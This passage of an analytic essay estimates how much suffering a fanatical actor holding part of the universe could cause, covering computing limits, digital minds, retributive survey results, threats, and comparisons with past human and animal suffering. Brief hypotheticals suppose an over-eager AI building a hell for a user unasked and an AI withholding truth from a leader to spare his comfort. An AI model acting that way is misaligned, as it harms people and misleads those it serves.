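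Sandberg's paper is mainly about "Jupiter brains", single computers the size of a planet. Putting everything in one place shortens signal delays between parts, but a solid ball of diamond would collapse under its own gravity if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres. Components made of ordinary molecules would start to break apart if they switched more than about 10^15 times per second, which limits the computer's speed.

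Heat limits the size of a single computer much more severely. A spherical computer produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface, so its largest possible radius is 3σT^4/P, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature and P is the power density. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this formula at 3,600 kelvin, where molecular matter melts. At that temperature, a sphere that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of at most 2 kilometres, and one that produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly like a current processor, at most 29 centimetres. At room temperature, the brain-like sphere could have a radius of about 10 centimetres, not much bigger than a head.

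A swarm avoids the problem by spreading small computers over an enormous area. Communication between them is slow, but separate minds can have experiences without communicating. The delays would hardly matter to an actor running a large number of isolated victims, though they would matter to one that wanted a single gigantic mind or a society whose members interacted across the whole swarm.

Bradbury proposed a "Matrioshka brain", in which nested shells of computers surround the star and each shell runs on the waste heat of the next one in. Wright finds that this gains nothing at Landauer's limit, because one outer shell can do all the computing that several could. Extra shells help if the hardware is less efficient. Five of them, the coldest at 10 kelvin, would provide about 3.6 times the star's output in useful work, and infinitely many would provide about 5.4 times. That still changes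 m by less than one order of magnitude.

Errors also need correcting. Heat occasionally puts a bit in the wrong state, and quantum effects can do so even when the bit is cold. Errors from heat become exponentially rarer as the energy barrier between the two states rises or the temperature falls. A swarm at room temperature could therefore use bits with a higher barrier, at slightly more energy per bit, so error correction would not reduce the number of minds by much.

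### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a patient actor might do better to wait. Sandberg and colleagues develop this idea into the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. The expansion of space keeps cooling the background radiation, which will reach a floor of 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin after about 1.4 trillion years. Faint radiation from the edge of the region that light can cross sets this floor. The temperature would then be 10^30 times lower than today, so a joule could erase 10^30 times as many bits. Under that assumption, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future could power more computing than burning the entire observable universe now. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause more errors than heat does.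 At 10^-8 kelvin, a joule could erase a few hundred million times as many bits as today.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out a serious flaw in this argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. The argument assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by dumping it into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But today's universe is full of objects that can absorb entropy because they are not yet in equilibrium. For example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of bits until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the two bodies can absorb, not on the temperature of outer space. A civilisation would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought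 that matter to equilibrium.

Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about this, and there is another reason not to multiply m by 10^30. A star shines whether or not anyone uses its light, and Wright shows that a swarm cannot store much of that light without getting so hot that it falls apart. An actor who waited would therefore have to either lose the light or dismantle the star.

An actor could still get more mind-seconds from the same fuel by running minds slowly, though fewer would happen at any one time. Bennett and his co-authors note that each step of a reversible computer loses energy to something like friction, and that slower steps lose less. The actor could also look for better fuel than starlight. A star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its whole life, and an actor that could extract more, perhaps by using black holes, might get hundreds of times as much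 energy from the same matter. Starlight is a convenient basis for the estimate, but a star system contains much more energy.

### Whether a computer could suffer

All the large figures depend on the assumption that running the right computation produces experience. Carlsmith's estimates cannot support this assumption because they concern only what a system can do. Bostrom assumes in his calculation that simulated people would have experiences like ours.

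Functionalists think the assumption is correct. On their view, a state is pain because of what it does: injury causes it, it holds attention, and it drives attempts to escape. Anything with the same internal organisation would then have the same pain, whatever it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a related view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement without the person being able to notice or report it, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

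John Searle thought this kind of reasoning confused a simulation with the thing simulated. A computer model of a storm gets nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a model of a brain to feel anything. Others who share his doubts link feeling to metabolism and to how a living body keeps itself alive. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes inside a system, so a brain simulation on a conventional chip would have almost none, while hardware with the brain's causal structure might have as much as a person.

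The disagreement is partly about whether experience is more like addition or digestion. A computer that simulates addition actually adds, but one that simulates digestion does not digest anything. Asking the digital mind would not settle the question, because an accurate simulation of a person in agony would report agony whether or not it felt any.

The right conversion also depends on which of these views is correct. If Tononi is right, the speed of ordinary chips is irrelevant, and brain-like hardware at 20 watts is the better guide. If functionalism is right but the relevant organisation goes down to the chemistry inside each cell, a mind might need far more than 10^15 operations per second, and the number of minds per star could fall by many orders of magnitude. If only living things can suffer, biological figures should replace all the digital ones in the table.

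### Biological people only

Bostrom's 2003 article includes a cautious alternative of about 10^10 biological humans per star, slightly more than Earth has now. *Superintelligence* is more cautious still and supposes that one star in ten has a planet suitable for a billion people, an average of 10^8 per star. An Effective Altruism Forum encyclopaedia entry edited by Pablo (2022) quotes a later estimate by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn of around 10^35 biological people over the whole future, compared with around 10^58 digital ones.

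Planets are a wasteful way to house people, though, because they catch so little of their star's light. People could instead live inside large cylinders that rotate to simulate gravity, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that such habitats would raise the total to perhaps 10^43 lives, which corresponds to about 10^16 people per star at any one time.

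A rough calculation suggests that the limit is higher still. A person needs about 100 watts of food. If crops store 1% of the sunlight they receive as food, that takes 10,000 watts of sunlight, and the Sun could feed around 4 × 10^22 people. Building material would run out sooner. With 1,000 tonnes of structure and radiation shielding per resident, about what NASA's 1975 design for a rotating habitat allowed, the matter in the four rocky planets would house roughly 10^19 people.

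A fanatical actor limited to biological victims might therefore have 10^8 to 10^19 of them per star, depending mostly on whether it built habitats for them. Ord's lower estimate is 10^21 reachable stars, so a 1% share would be 10^19 stars. At 10^10 people per star, the actor would rule 10^29 people, over 10^19 times as many as are alive today. With the lowest of Bostrom's star counts, 10^18, the same share would give it 10^26 people. But it would have to raise, feed and guard all of them, whereas copying a digital mind would take almost no resources.

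## What part of its share a fanatical actor would spend on suffering

The suffering fraction, d in the formula, is the part of a fanatical actor's share that runs minds in pain, and it depends on what the actor wants. An actor that ruled millions of galaxies might cause little suffering in them if it filled them with temples, monuments or contented believers. It might also kill its enemies quickly, which would be an atrocity but would leave none of them alive to suffer afterwards. The fraction could be large if the actor believes that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment, enjoys other people's pain, uses suffering in threats, or doesn't care how the minds that work for it feel.

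### Punishment without end

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good in itself as well as useful for deterring others. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, but they want to punish only a few serious offenders, and not in extreme or permanent ways. Fanatics may drop both limits and think no punishment is too severe for anyone outside their group.

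Althaus and his co-authors see signs of retributive motives in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison Tuol Sleng. Torture there helped to frighten people and extract information, but it often seemed worse than those purposes required. This is fairly weak evidence, since unrestrained sadistic guards would produce the same excess.

The religious version worries them most, because hell is central to Christianity and Islam, which together have more than four billion followers. To their knowledge, no serious theologian has ever advocated using technology to build a hell. In both religions God alone created hell and judges who goes there, so most believers would regard a human imitation as blasphemy. Many Christians think God will eventually save everyone, or that the unsaved cease to exist, and Sufi Muslims emphasise mercy over retribution. The danger would come from people who misread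 the doctrine or want an excuse for cruelty.

Some believers have tried to fulfil prophecies through their own actions. ISIS spent resources on holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy places a final battle there. Althaus and his co-authors speculate that a fanatic with advanced technology might try to make scriptural descriptions of heaven and hell come true. An AI that was too eager to please might even do this without being told to, for a user who expected to see the damned from paradise. Dabiq shows that fanatics will make sacrifices to fulfil a text, but it doesn't show that they would choose to fulfil descriptions of hell.

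Retributive hatred doesn't require belief in an afterlife. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he insists he would never want to act on it. A secular regime could decide that "traitors" or "counter-revolutionaries" deserve torture.

In principle, a retributivist is satisfied once every offender has suffered enough, but that never happens if offenders deserve to suffer forever. Paying the actor to stop may not work, because fanatics often treat their aims as sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. Offering them compensation can make them angrier and less willing to compromise.

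### How many people say they want a hell

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them for analysis. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements:

- If hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
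- If they could create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, they would.
- The world should have a system of this kind.

Participants also said how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what proportion of all people deserve it forever. The researchers called an answer "consistent and concerning" only if the participant agreed with a statement, chose "Forever", and gave a proportion of at least 1%. The table shows how many participants met all three conditions.

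| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Most people in both China and the UK are atheists or agnostics, yet the two countries are in different columns, so religion alone doesn't explain the results. Across all countries, more than half of participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or more. With eight billion people alive, 1% is 80 million people and 7% is 560 million.

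Support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism. The sadism questionnaire contained nothing about people deserving to suffer, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the correlation. Support also correlated with several items about fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37. The highest correlation was with the view that society should always follow the participant's own core principles, whether or not other people agree. The belief that some people, texts or traditions are always right and beyond doubt had a correlation of 0.32. These correlations are modest. Even the highest accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people, and some of the correlation could come from participants who tend to agree with any statement.

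### How far to trust the answers

Many participants contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserve such pain. Agreement that we should create hell was 18–20% in the US and UK and 51–57% in the other four countries. Counting only participants who answered consistently makes the headline figures much lower and probably more accurate.

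The researchers excluded about two-thirds of respondents. Participants had to pass two attention checks, report that they had answered honestly, and give a plausible age and compatible proportions. For example, someone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever was excluded. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed. Excluding careless answers is standard practice, but the few people left may differ from the rest of the population. Stricter criteria left a sample of 748, which gave similar but somewhat less retributive results. This suggests that careless answering still accounts for some of the apparent support.

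The samples came from online survey platforms and were not nationally representative. In the US, 39% of respondents from Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another US sample, which was much closer to representative surveys. Professional translators worked on the questions, but words such as "evil" and "deserving" may still have different associations in different languages.

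The questions were also hypothetical. Althaus and his co-authors concede that a respondent rushing to finish may treat the hell question as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. They reply that powerful AI could make carrying out a preference as easy as answering a survey, because the AI could ask people what they want and then do it. People can also do harm from a distance that they could not do in person, as with the crew that bombed Hiroshima, who probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

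This reply has some force, but it concerns whether people would act at all. The survey is decent evidence that a minority in each of these countries has retributive attitudes of the relevant kind. But participants never had to choose between punishing offenders and using the same resources for something else, so we can learn very little about d from their answers.

### Enjoyment of others' pain

A sadist wants the experience of hurting someone or watching them suffer. That limits the number of victims, because a person can only pay attention to so many. Suppose a sadist kept a million digital victims, each running on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Together they would need 20 megawatts, about as much as a small town. That is roughly 5 × 10^-20 of the Sun's output, so for a sadist with many galaxies, d could be close to zero.

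The number of victims could grow if the sadist made copies of itself, each with its own victims, or if it enjoyed knowing how many people were suffering without having to watch them. However, Althaus and his co-authors expect most malevolent people to be opportunistic, and more willing than fanatics to give up cruelty in a trade. Other actors might offer a sadist territory, status or pleasures that it liked more than cruelty. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, some people with dark traits would remove their cruel urges if they could, while others see empathy as a weakness and would keep theirs.

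A sadist with an ideology would be more dangerous than someone with only one of those traits. The ideology would give the sadist a reason to keep adding victims after the sadist's own enjoyment had levelled off, and would let the sadist still feel virtuous.

### How threats turn resources into suffering

Someone who makes a threat usually wants a concession, and would prefer to get it without carrying out the threat. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses whether people with different values could still reach a very good future. In one of its examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can demand resources from Bob and threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals if he refuses. She can do this without hating animals, as long as she knows that Bob cares about them.

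If Bob gives in, the animals are safe for the moment, though Alice may come back with a bigger demand. If he refuses, Alice must either use resources on something she doesn't want or lose credibility. She may carry out the threat so that the next person takes her seriously. Her d is the fraction of her share that she commits to threats, multiplied by the fraction of those threats she carries out. For example, an actor that commits a tenth of its share and carries out one threat in a hundred has a d of one in a thousand.

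Fanatics are especially bad partners in this kind of bargaining. Althaus and his co-authors argue that people find a fanatic's threats more believable than its promises. The target knows that the fanatic considers it evil, so it has little reason to expect that giving in will make it safe. They compare this to Finland in 1939, which refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to demand more afterwards, and war followed. A target that doubts the promise is more likely to refuse, and a fanatic who regards compromise as betrayal is more likely to carry out its threat.

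An actor may also threaten more suffering when the stakes are higher, since a demand for a galaxy needs a bigger threat behind it than a demand for a planet. In an interview that Althaus and his co-authors cite, the philosopher Will MacAskill raised the further risk that actors might change their own preferences so that they really value suffering, because this would strengthen their bargaining position. They would then still want to cause suffering even after others made concessions.

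We don't know how often powerful actors would make such threats or carry them out. Little public research exists, partly because, as Forethought notes, learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. An agreement banning them would help, but Forethought is unsure whether all parties would accept one or whether it would last.

### Minds used as labour

If an actor runs digital minds as workers, their suffering is a by-product, but the number of workers could grow with the economy and take up a large part of the actor's share. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that a fanatical regime might treat such minds in whatever way made them most productive, even if they suffered extremely. A commenter on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that painful stimuli could be the most effective way to train AI systems to obey. The commenter compares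 this to factory farming, which made meat cheaper by treating animals worse.

This actor would be completely satisfied with painless methods that worked equally well. It might even accept slightly worse methods if somebody compensated it for the lost output. A fanatic might refuse the compensation if it thought the workers deserved their pain, in which case its motive would be partly retributive.

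Designers might also avoid the problem by creating workers who enjoy their work. Forethought worries that willing servitude could still be morally bad, but it would not increase d. If the workers did suffer, d could be high while the average intensity, i, was well below that of deliberate torture.

### Whether the want grows with the share

Most people would probably be content with one or two galaxies, and an egoist gains nothing from a galaxy too distant to visit. Someone with a moral aim may want every galaxy, because each one can hold more of what they consider good. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if we can't make AI systems reliably safe, we could still reduce the risk by building ones whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. Althaus and his co-authors cite this paper for the related claim that people's moral preferences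 tend to take more resources to satisfy than selfish ones. They think this applies strongly to fanatics, for whom perhaps "no victory is total enough, no punishment severe enough".

A simple model shows why this matters for d. Suppose an actor with total resources R spends x on itself and y on punishment. Its satisfaction is

A ln x + By,

where A and B are constants. The logarithm means that each doubling of personal spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, while each extra unit of punishment always adds B. An extra unit of personal spending adds A/x, so the actor spends on itself until A/x equals B, which happens at x = A/B. Everything beyond that goes to punishment, and

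d = 1 – A/(BR).

Even a weak desire to punish people could determine how an actor uses almost all of its resources, if that desire never levels off. Suppose the desire is so weak that the actor would spend nothing on punishment until it owned a whole galaxy. With 1% of the affectable universe, or about 200 million galaxies, it would keep one for itself and use the rest to punish people.

The result changes if satisfaction from punishment also has diminishing returns. If that satisfaction grows logarithmically, as satisfaction from comfort does, the actor divides its resources in fixed proportions however rich it becomes. An actor that gave punishment a ninth of the weight of its own comfort would spend 10% on punishment. If the actor stops caring once it has punished everyone on a list, d falls towards zero as its share of the universe grows.

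A fanatic may also have several moral aims whose value to it never levels off, such as creating more believers in paradise or building more shrines. If each unit of resources spent on paradise is worth even slightly more to it than a unit spent on punishment, it will spend everything on paradise. An actor with cosmic ambitions will therefore have a high d only if it prefers punishing enemies to its other grand projects, or values a mixture of them.

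Selfish wants don't always level off either. Forethought points out that some people might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. The behaviour of the very rich is also only weak evidence that wealth shifts spending from selfish to moral aims. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. But no billionaire has anything like a galaxy, so we can't tell how far selfish wants would level off at that scale.

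Existing regimes provide some evidence that fanatics will put ideology or power ahead of comfort. North Korea probably spends about 25% of its GDP on its military and nuclear programme, while nearly half its people are malnourished. But that spending helps the regime survive, so it is poor evidence of how the regime would behave if it were rich and safe.

### Whether the offenders would run out

The strongest reason to expect a low d is that the actor may have few people to punish relative to its resources. Running digital copies of all eight billion people now alive, at 20 watts each, would take 160 billion watts, around a millionth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A 1% share of the affectable universe contains at least 10^19 stars, so an actor that punished every living person this way would still have practically all its resources left.

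An actor that wanted more victims could run many copies of each offender. It would have to believe that a copy inherits the original's guilt, which is strange, but someone who already believes in collective guilt could hold that view. It could also create new minds to punish. Punishing minds that have done nothing is hard to describe as justice, so a sincere retributivist might object, though a sadist would have no reason to.

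New offenders could also appear without anyone creating them to be punished. If the actor's own population grew to fill its galaxies and it always condemned 1% of that population, the number of victims would grow with the share. Althaus and his co-authors describe how "purity spirals" could sustain these condemnations. Members of a movement compete to prove their commitment by proposing ever harsher punishments or wider definitions of the enemy. People who had been loyal enough a year earlier become suspects, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Both episodes ended, partly because they threatened the people running them, so a spiral that lasted for millions of years would need leaders who were immune to it.

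The actor might also make its own followers suffer if it believed that pain purifies. Althaus and his co-authors call both this idea and the purity spiral far-fetched.

A fixed list of offenders doesn't necessarily limit the total suffering, because the actor might want each of them to suffer for as long as possible. It could save fuel to extend the punishment, or run the victims' minds faster so that they experienced more time. Finite resources can't sustain pain forever, so an actor that wanted literally eternal punishment could always use more resources.

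### Whether reflection would soften the actor

Some writers hope that powerful people would become kinder if they had enough time and good advice. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, reflected more and were more like the people they wished they were. Forethought considers the argument that much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, which superintelligent advisers could help people correct. Fanatical hatred often depends on factual mistakes, such as the belief that the out-group causes nearly every misfortune.

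Yudkowsky also imagined a terrorist group that built an AI that did what the group intended. He suggested that this might require enough humility to see the danger of simply giving the AI the group's own commandments, and to include the rest of the world's values. Althaus and his co-authors reply that the group could steal the technology or adapt what others had made, and so gain the power without that humility. Fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming more open-minded.

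Their deeper objection is that a fanatic might think it an improvement to become more devout and less merciful, and under Yudkowsky's proposal he would become so. Fanatics often want the world to confirm their beliefs more than they want to find out whether those beliefs are true. The man who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. Learning the truth would also be extremely painful for a leader who had killed thousands of people for a false belief, and an AI that cared about his comfort might keep it from him.

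Forethought has similar doubts about people in general. Politicians choose advisers who share their worldview, and people with AI advisers could do the same. Someone might allow only reflection that starts from a particular faith and can never leave it. Even a good argument might fail to persuade someone who would need a million years of thought to appreciate it.

But beliefs that people regard as divine sometimes change. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, which the church had endorsed until then. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought uses this case to show how outside pressure affects moral beliefs. The case also shows that a movement can drop a doctrine without giving up its belief in revelation. A fanatical actor that was secure in its own galaxies would face much less such pressure,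 so its values would have to soften from within.

Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some fanatics might agree to an open-minded process if others presented it as a way to prove them right. Fanatics who are certain of their beliefs should expect more knowledge to confirm them. This approach might work on sincere believers, and many fanatics are capable of reform. It gives no protection against a leader who refuses to start the process or ignores its result.

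### Low, middle and high values

The values below are illustrations, not estimates, because no evidence determines d even roughly. They are for a 1% share, assuming it contains 10^19 stars that could each support 10^25 minds.

| Illustration | What the actor does | Suffering fraction (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Punishes one copy of everyone alive today, and nobody else | about 10^-34 |
| Middle | Uses a tenth of its share to run its own population, and punishes 1% of that population | 10^-3 |
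| High | Makes punishment its main aim, and uses the other half of its share for defence, expansion and its members | 0.5 |

For the low value, the number of victims stays at eight billion however large the actor's share is, so d falls as the share grows. For the middle and high values, d stays the same, so the number of victims grows in proportion to the share. Many fanatical actors would have a d of zero, because they would kill, convert or expel their enemies instead of keeping them in pain.

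The average value of d depends mostly on how likely the high case is. If an actor had a 1% chance of spending half its share on punishment and otherwise spent none of it that way, its average d would be 0.005, five times the middle value.

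## Comparing the result with all suffering so far

Checking the claim about one percent requires an estimate of H, the suffering that has already happened. Nobody can measure H directly, but demographers and biologists have estimated how many humans and animals have lived, and multiplying those numbers by how long they lived gives mind-seconds. If the reference level is severe pain, counting every mind-second at that level (i = 1) gives an upper limit on H, because most people, and presumably most animals, don't spend their whole lives in severe pain. Using an upper limit makes the claim harder to satisfy.

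### Human life

The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation, estimates that 117 billion people have been born since modern humans appeared around 190,000 BCE. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* divides the past into periods, assumes steady growth within each, and applies a birth rate to the population. That rate is 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE and lower afterwards. No demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time that humans have existed. At an average lifespan of 30 years, the total is

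117 × 10^9 × 30 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 mind-seconds.

*The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) gets almost the same result by combining PRB's birth figures with the life expectancy of each period. Its total is 3.7 trillion years of life, about 31 years per birth, including years that people now alive have yet to live.

Both figures are probably too high. In a stable population, 80 births per 1,000 people a year implies an average lifespan of 12.5 years, and PRB thinks life expectancy was only about 10 years for most of history. Fabiano and Clare consider such short lifespans implausible, since hunter-gatherers live for more than 30 years on average. But if people lived that long, there must have been far fewer births than PRB assumes. With the lifespans that PRB's model implies, Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion years. Multiplying PRB's population figures by time, which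 requires no lifespan assumption, gives about 2 trillion.

PRB's table also seems to contain an error. It lists 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, but a population that grew from 2 to 5 million over those 42,000 years would have had around 11 billion at PRB's birth rate. Correcting this raises the total by less than a tenth. Fabiano and Clare put plausible estimates at 50 to 150 billion births. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* suggests that 117 billion is far too small, but even ten times as many people would add only one order of magnitude.

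How much of this time was suffering depends on how bad an experience must be to count. Fabiano and Clare estimate that women have spent between 0.004% and 0.018% of all human life-years in labour. They estimate that people have spent nearly a quarter of all life-years in slavery, but call that figure very uncertain.

### Animals

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls factory farming "arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time". Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?* puts the number of farmed land animals alive in 2007 at 24 billion, including 18 billion chickens. Farmers kill many more each year, because a meat chicken may live for only six weeks, but mind-seconds depend on the number alive at any one time. A century with 24 billion farmed animals contains 7.6 × 10^19 mind-seconds, about two-thirds of the human total.

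Wild vertebrates add far more to the total because there are more of them and they have existed for much longer. Reducing Suffering gives what it calls amateur estimates of 100 to 400 billion birds, up to a trillion mammals, up to 10^14 each of reptiles and amphibians, and between 10^13 and 10^15 fish, possibly more. Fish have existed for about 500 million years. If there were always as many as now, they have lived through 1.6 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^31 mind-seconds, at least a billion times the human total.

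Small invertebrates are even more numerous. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combines measurements from about 500 sites and estimates that 10^19 arthropods live in the world's soil, give or take a factor of two. Over 95% of them are mites and springtails, which are not insects. There are only about 5 × 10^16 ants. The popular figure of 10^19 insects is therefore closer to the number of all land arthropods.

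Live Science uses that figure to estimate that 4.5 × 10^27 animals have ever lived. It multiplies the number of insects alive today by the number of insect species that have ever existed, 385 million. This makes little sense, since the first number already includes every living species. The result is still roughly what one would get by assuming that the whole population is replaced once a year for 400 million years. The comparison here doesn't need the number of animals that ever lived, because population multiplied by time gives mind-seconds directly:

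10^19 × 4 × 10^8 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^35.

This assumes the number of arthropods has stayed near today's level for 400 million years, which is only a guess. Including nematodes, which are tiny worms, would raise the total. Reducing Suffering puts their number at 10^20 to 10^22, so over 500 million years they could add as many as 1.6 × 10^38 mind-seconds.

### How much an insect counts

In the figure of 1.3 × 10^35, a second of a mite's life counts as much as a second of a human's, which few people believe is right. A mite may feel nothing, or much less than a person. We can allow for both possibilities by multiplying each mind-second by a weight between 0 and 1.

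| Weight of one arthropod | Reason for choosing it | Total over 400 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It counts as much as a human | 1.3 × 10^35 |
| 10^-3 | Arbitrary middle value | 1.3 × 10^32 |
| 10^-7 | Roughly its share of a human's neurons | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 10^-11 | Roughly a dust mite's brain volume relative to a human's | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 0 | It feels nothing | 0 |

The weight of 10^-7 comes from an estimate in Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2017) that Earth has between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons. The post suggests that small land arthropods, fish and nematodes each account for around a third of them. A third of the total, divided among 10^19 arthropods, is 3,000 to 30,000 neurons each, or roughly 10^-7 of the about 86 billion in a human brain.

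By the same estimate, the whole animal kingdom has as many neurons as 1 to 12 trillion human brains, which over 500 million years comes to between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29 mind-seconds. Neuron count is a crude measure, because nobody knows whether an animal with a thousand times as many neurons suffers a thousand times as much. But 10^29 is a reasonable middle figure for H, between 1.1 × 10^20 for humans alone and 1.3 × 10^35 with arthropods at full weight.

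### How long it would take to match the past

At 20 watts per mind, a star like the Sun could run 1.9 × 10^25 digital minds at once. Dividing the human total by that number gives

1.1 × 10^20 ÷ (1.9 × 10^25) ≈ 6 × 10^-6 seconds,

or six microseconds. The table does the same division for other populations and for the two larger values of H. It assumes that all the minds are in pain at the reference level.

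| Victims | Number at once | Humans only | Animals, by neurons | Arthropods at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 × 10^9 | 440 years | 400 billion years | 5 × 10^17 years |
| Biological people in one galaxy | 10^18 | 2 minutes | 3,200 years | 4 billion years |
| Digital minds around one star | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6 microseconds | 90 minutes | 210 years |
| Biological people in 1% of the affectable universe | 10^26 | 1 microsecond | 17 minutes | 40 years |
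| Digital minds in 1% of the affectable universe | 10^44 | 10^-24 seconds | 10^-15 seconds | 10^-9 seconds |

The rows for biological people assume ten billion people in each settled system and one settled star in a thousand. The galaxy figure is based on 100 billion stars; with the Milky Way's 250 billion, the time would fall from two minutes to about 45 seconds. The last two rows use 10^19 stars, the lower estimate for a 1% share, and the last row also uses 10^25 minds per star. Counting nematodes at full weight as well would raise the time for one star from 210 years to about 260,000 years.

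Eight billion people in constant pain on Earth would match the suffering of all human history in 440 years. An actor with even one star could therefore exceed that total fairly easily. A total that also included arthropod suffering at full weight would be much harder to exceed.

### Changing one factor at a time

A fanatical actor probably wouldn't use its whole share to cause suffering. In the starting case, the actor holds 1% of 10^21 stars, each of which could support 10^25 digital minds, and keeps a thousandth of that capacity in pain at the reference level for a million years. This would cause about 3 × 10^54 mind-seconds of suffering. Each row below changes only one factor.

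| Change | Multiple of all human life | Multiple of arthropods at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^34 | 10^19 |
| Probes travel at 2% of the speed of light | 10^29 | 10^14 |
| One star supports 10^22 minds | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| Only biological people can suffer | 10^16 | 25 |
| The actor spends half its share on suffering | 10^37 | 10^22 |
| The actor punishes one copy of everyone alive today | 2,300 | 2 × 10^-12 |
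| The pain is 100 times as bad as the reference level | 10^36 | 10^21 |
| The pain is a hundredth as bad | 10^32 | 10^17 |
| The punishment lasts one year | 10^28 | 10^13 |

Only the row with a fixed list of victims falls below the highest value of H, and it would fall below the neuron-weighted value too. An actor with such a list would still cause 2,300 times as much suffering as human history contains. The result therefore depends much more on whether the actor keeps looking for new victims than on how intensely it makes them suffer.

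Limiting the victims to biological people makes the next largest difference, lowering the total by 18 orders of magnitude. Rotating habitats that held 10^16 people around every star would recover 9 of those 18.

### The smallest share that would be enough

The next table shows what share the actor would need to match each value of H. It still assumes a suffering fraction of a thousandth, pain at the reference level and a duration of a million years, but varies how far civilisation spreads and who can suffer.

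| Where civilisation spreads | Humans only | Animals, by neurons | Arthropods at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe, digital minds | 4 × 10^-37 | 3 × 10^-28 | 4 × 10^-22 |
| Affectable universe, biological people | 4 × 10^-19 | 3 × 10^-10 | 0.04% |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^-27 | 10^-18 | 2 × 10^-12 |
| Milky Way, biological people | 10^-9 | impossible | impossible |
| Solar system, digital minds | 4 × 10^-16 | 3 × 10^-7 | 40% |
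| Earth, ten billion people | 35% | impossible | impossible |

One star is 10^-21 of the affectable universe, so every figure in the first row represents less than one star. A 1% share is enough to match all three values of H if civilisation spreads across the affectable universe, or if it spreads across only the Milky Way but includes digital minds that can suffer. If civilisation stays in the Milky Way and digital minds can't suffer, 1% is enough to match only the suffering in human history. If civilisation stays on Earth, with ten billion people, 1% is too little to match even human history.

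These thresholds change in proportion to the assumptions. If the actor spent a millionth of its share on suffering instead of a thousandth, each threshold would be a thousand times higher. Biological victims spread across the affectable universe would then no longer be enough to exceed all suffering so far if arthropod suffering is counted at full weight.

### Capacity and population

All these calculations start from what a region of space could support. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the number of people who could live somewhere is a poor guide to the number who will. He is criticizing the argument for preventing human extinction, which uses the same kind of capacity estimate. For example, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suppose that the Milky Way could support 10^25 lives per century for 10^11 centuries,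 for a total of 10^36 future lives.

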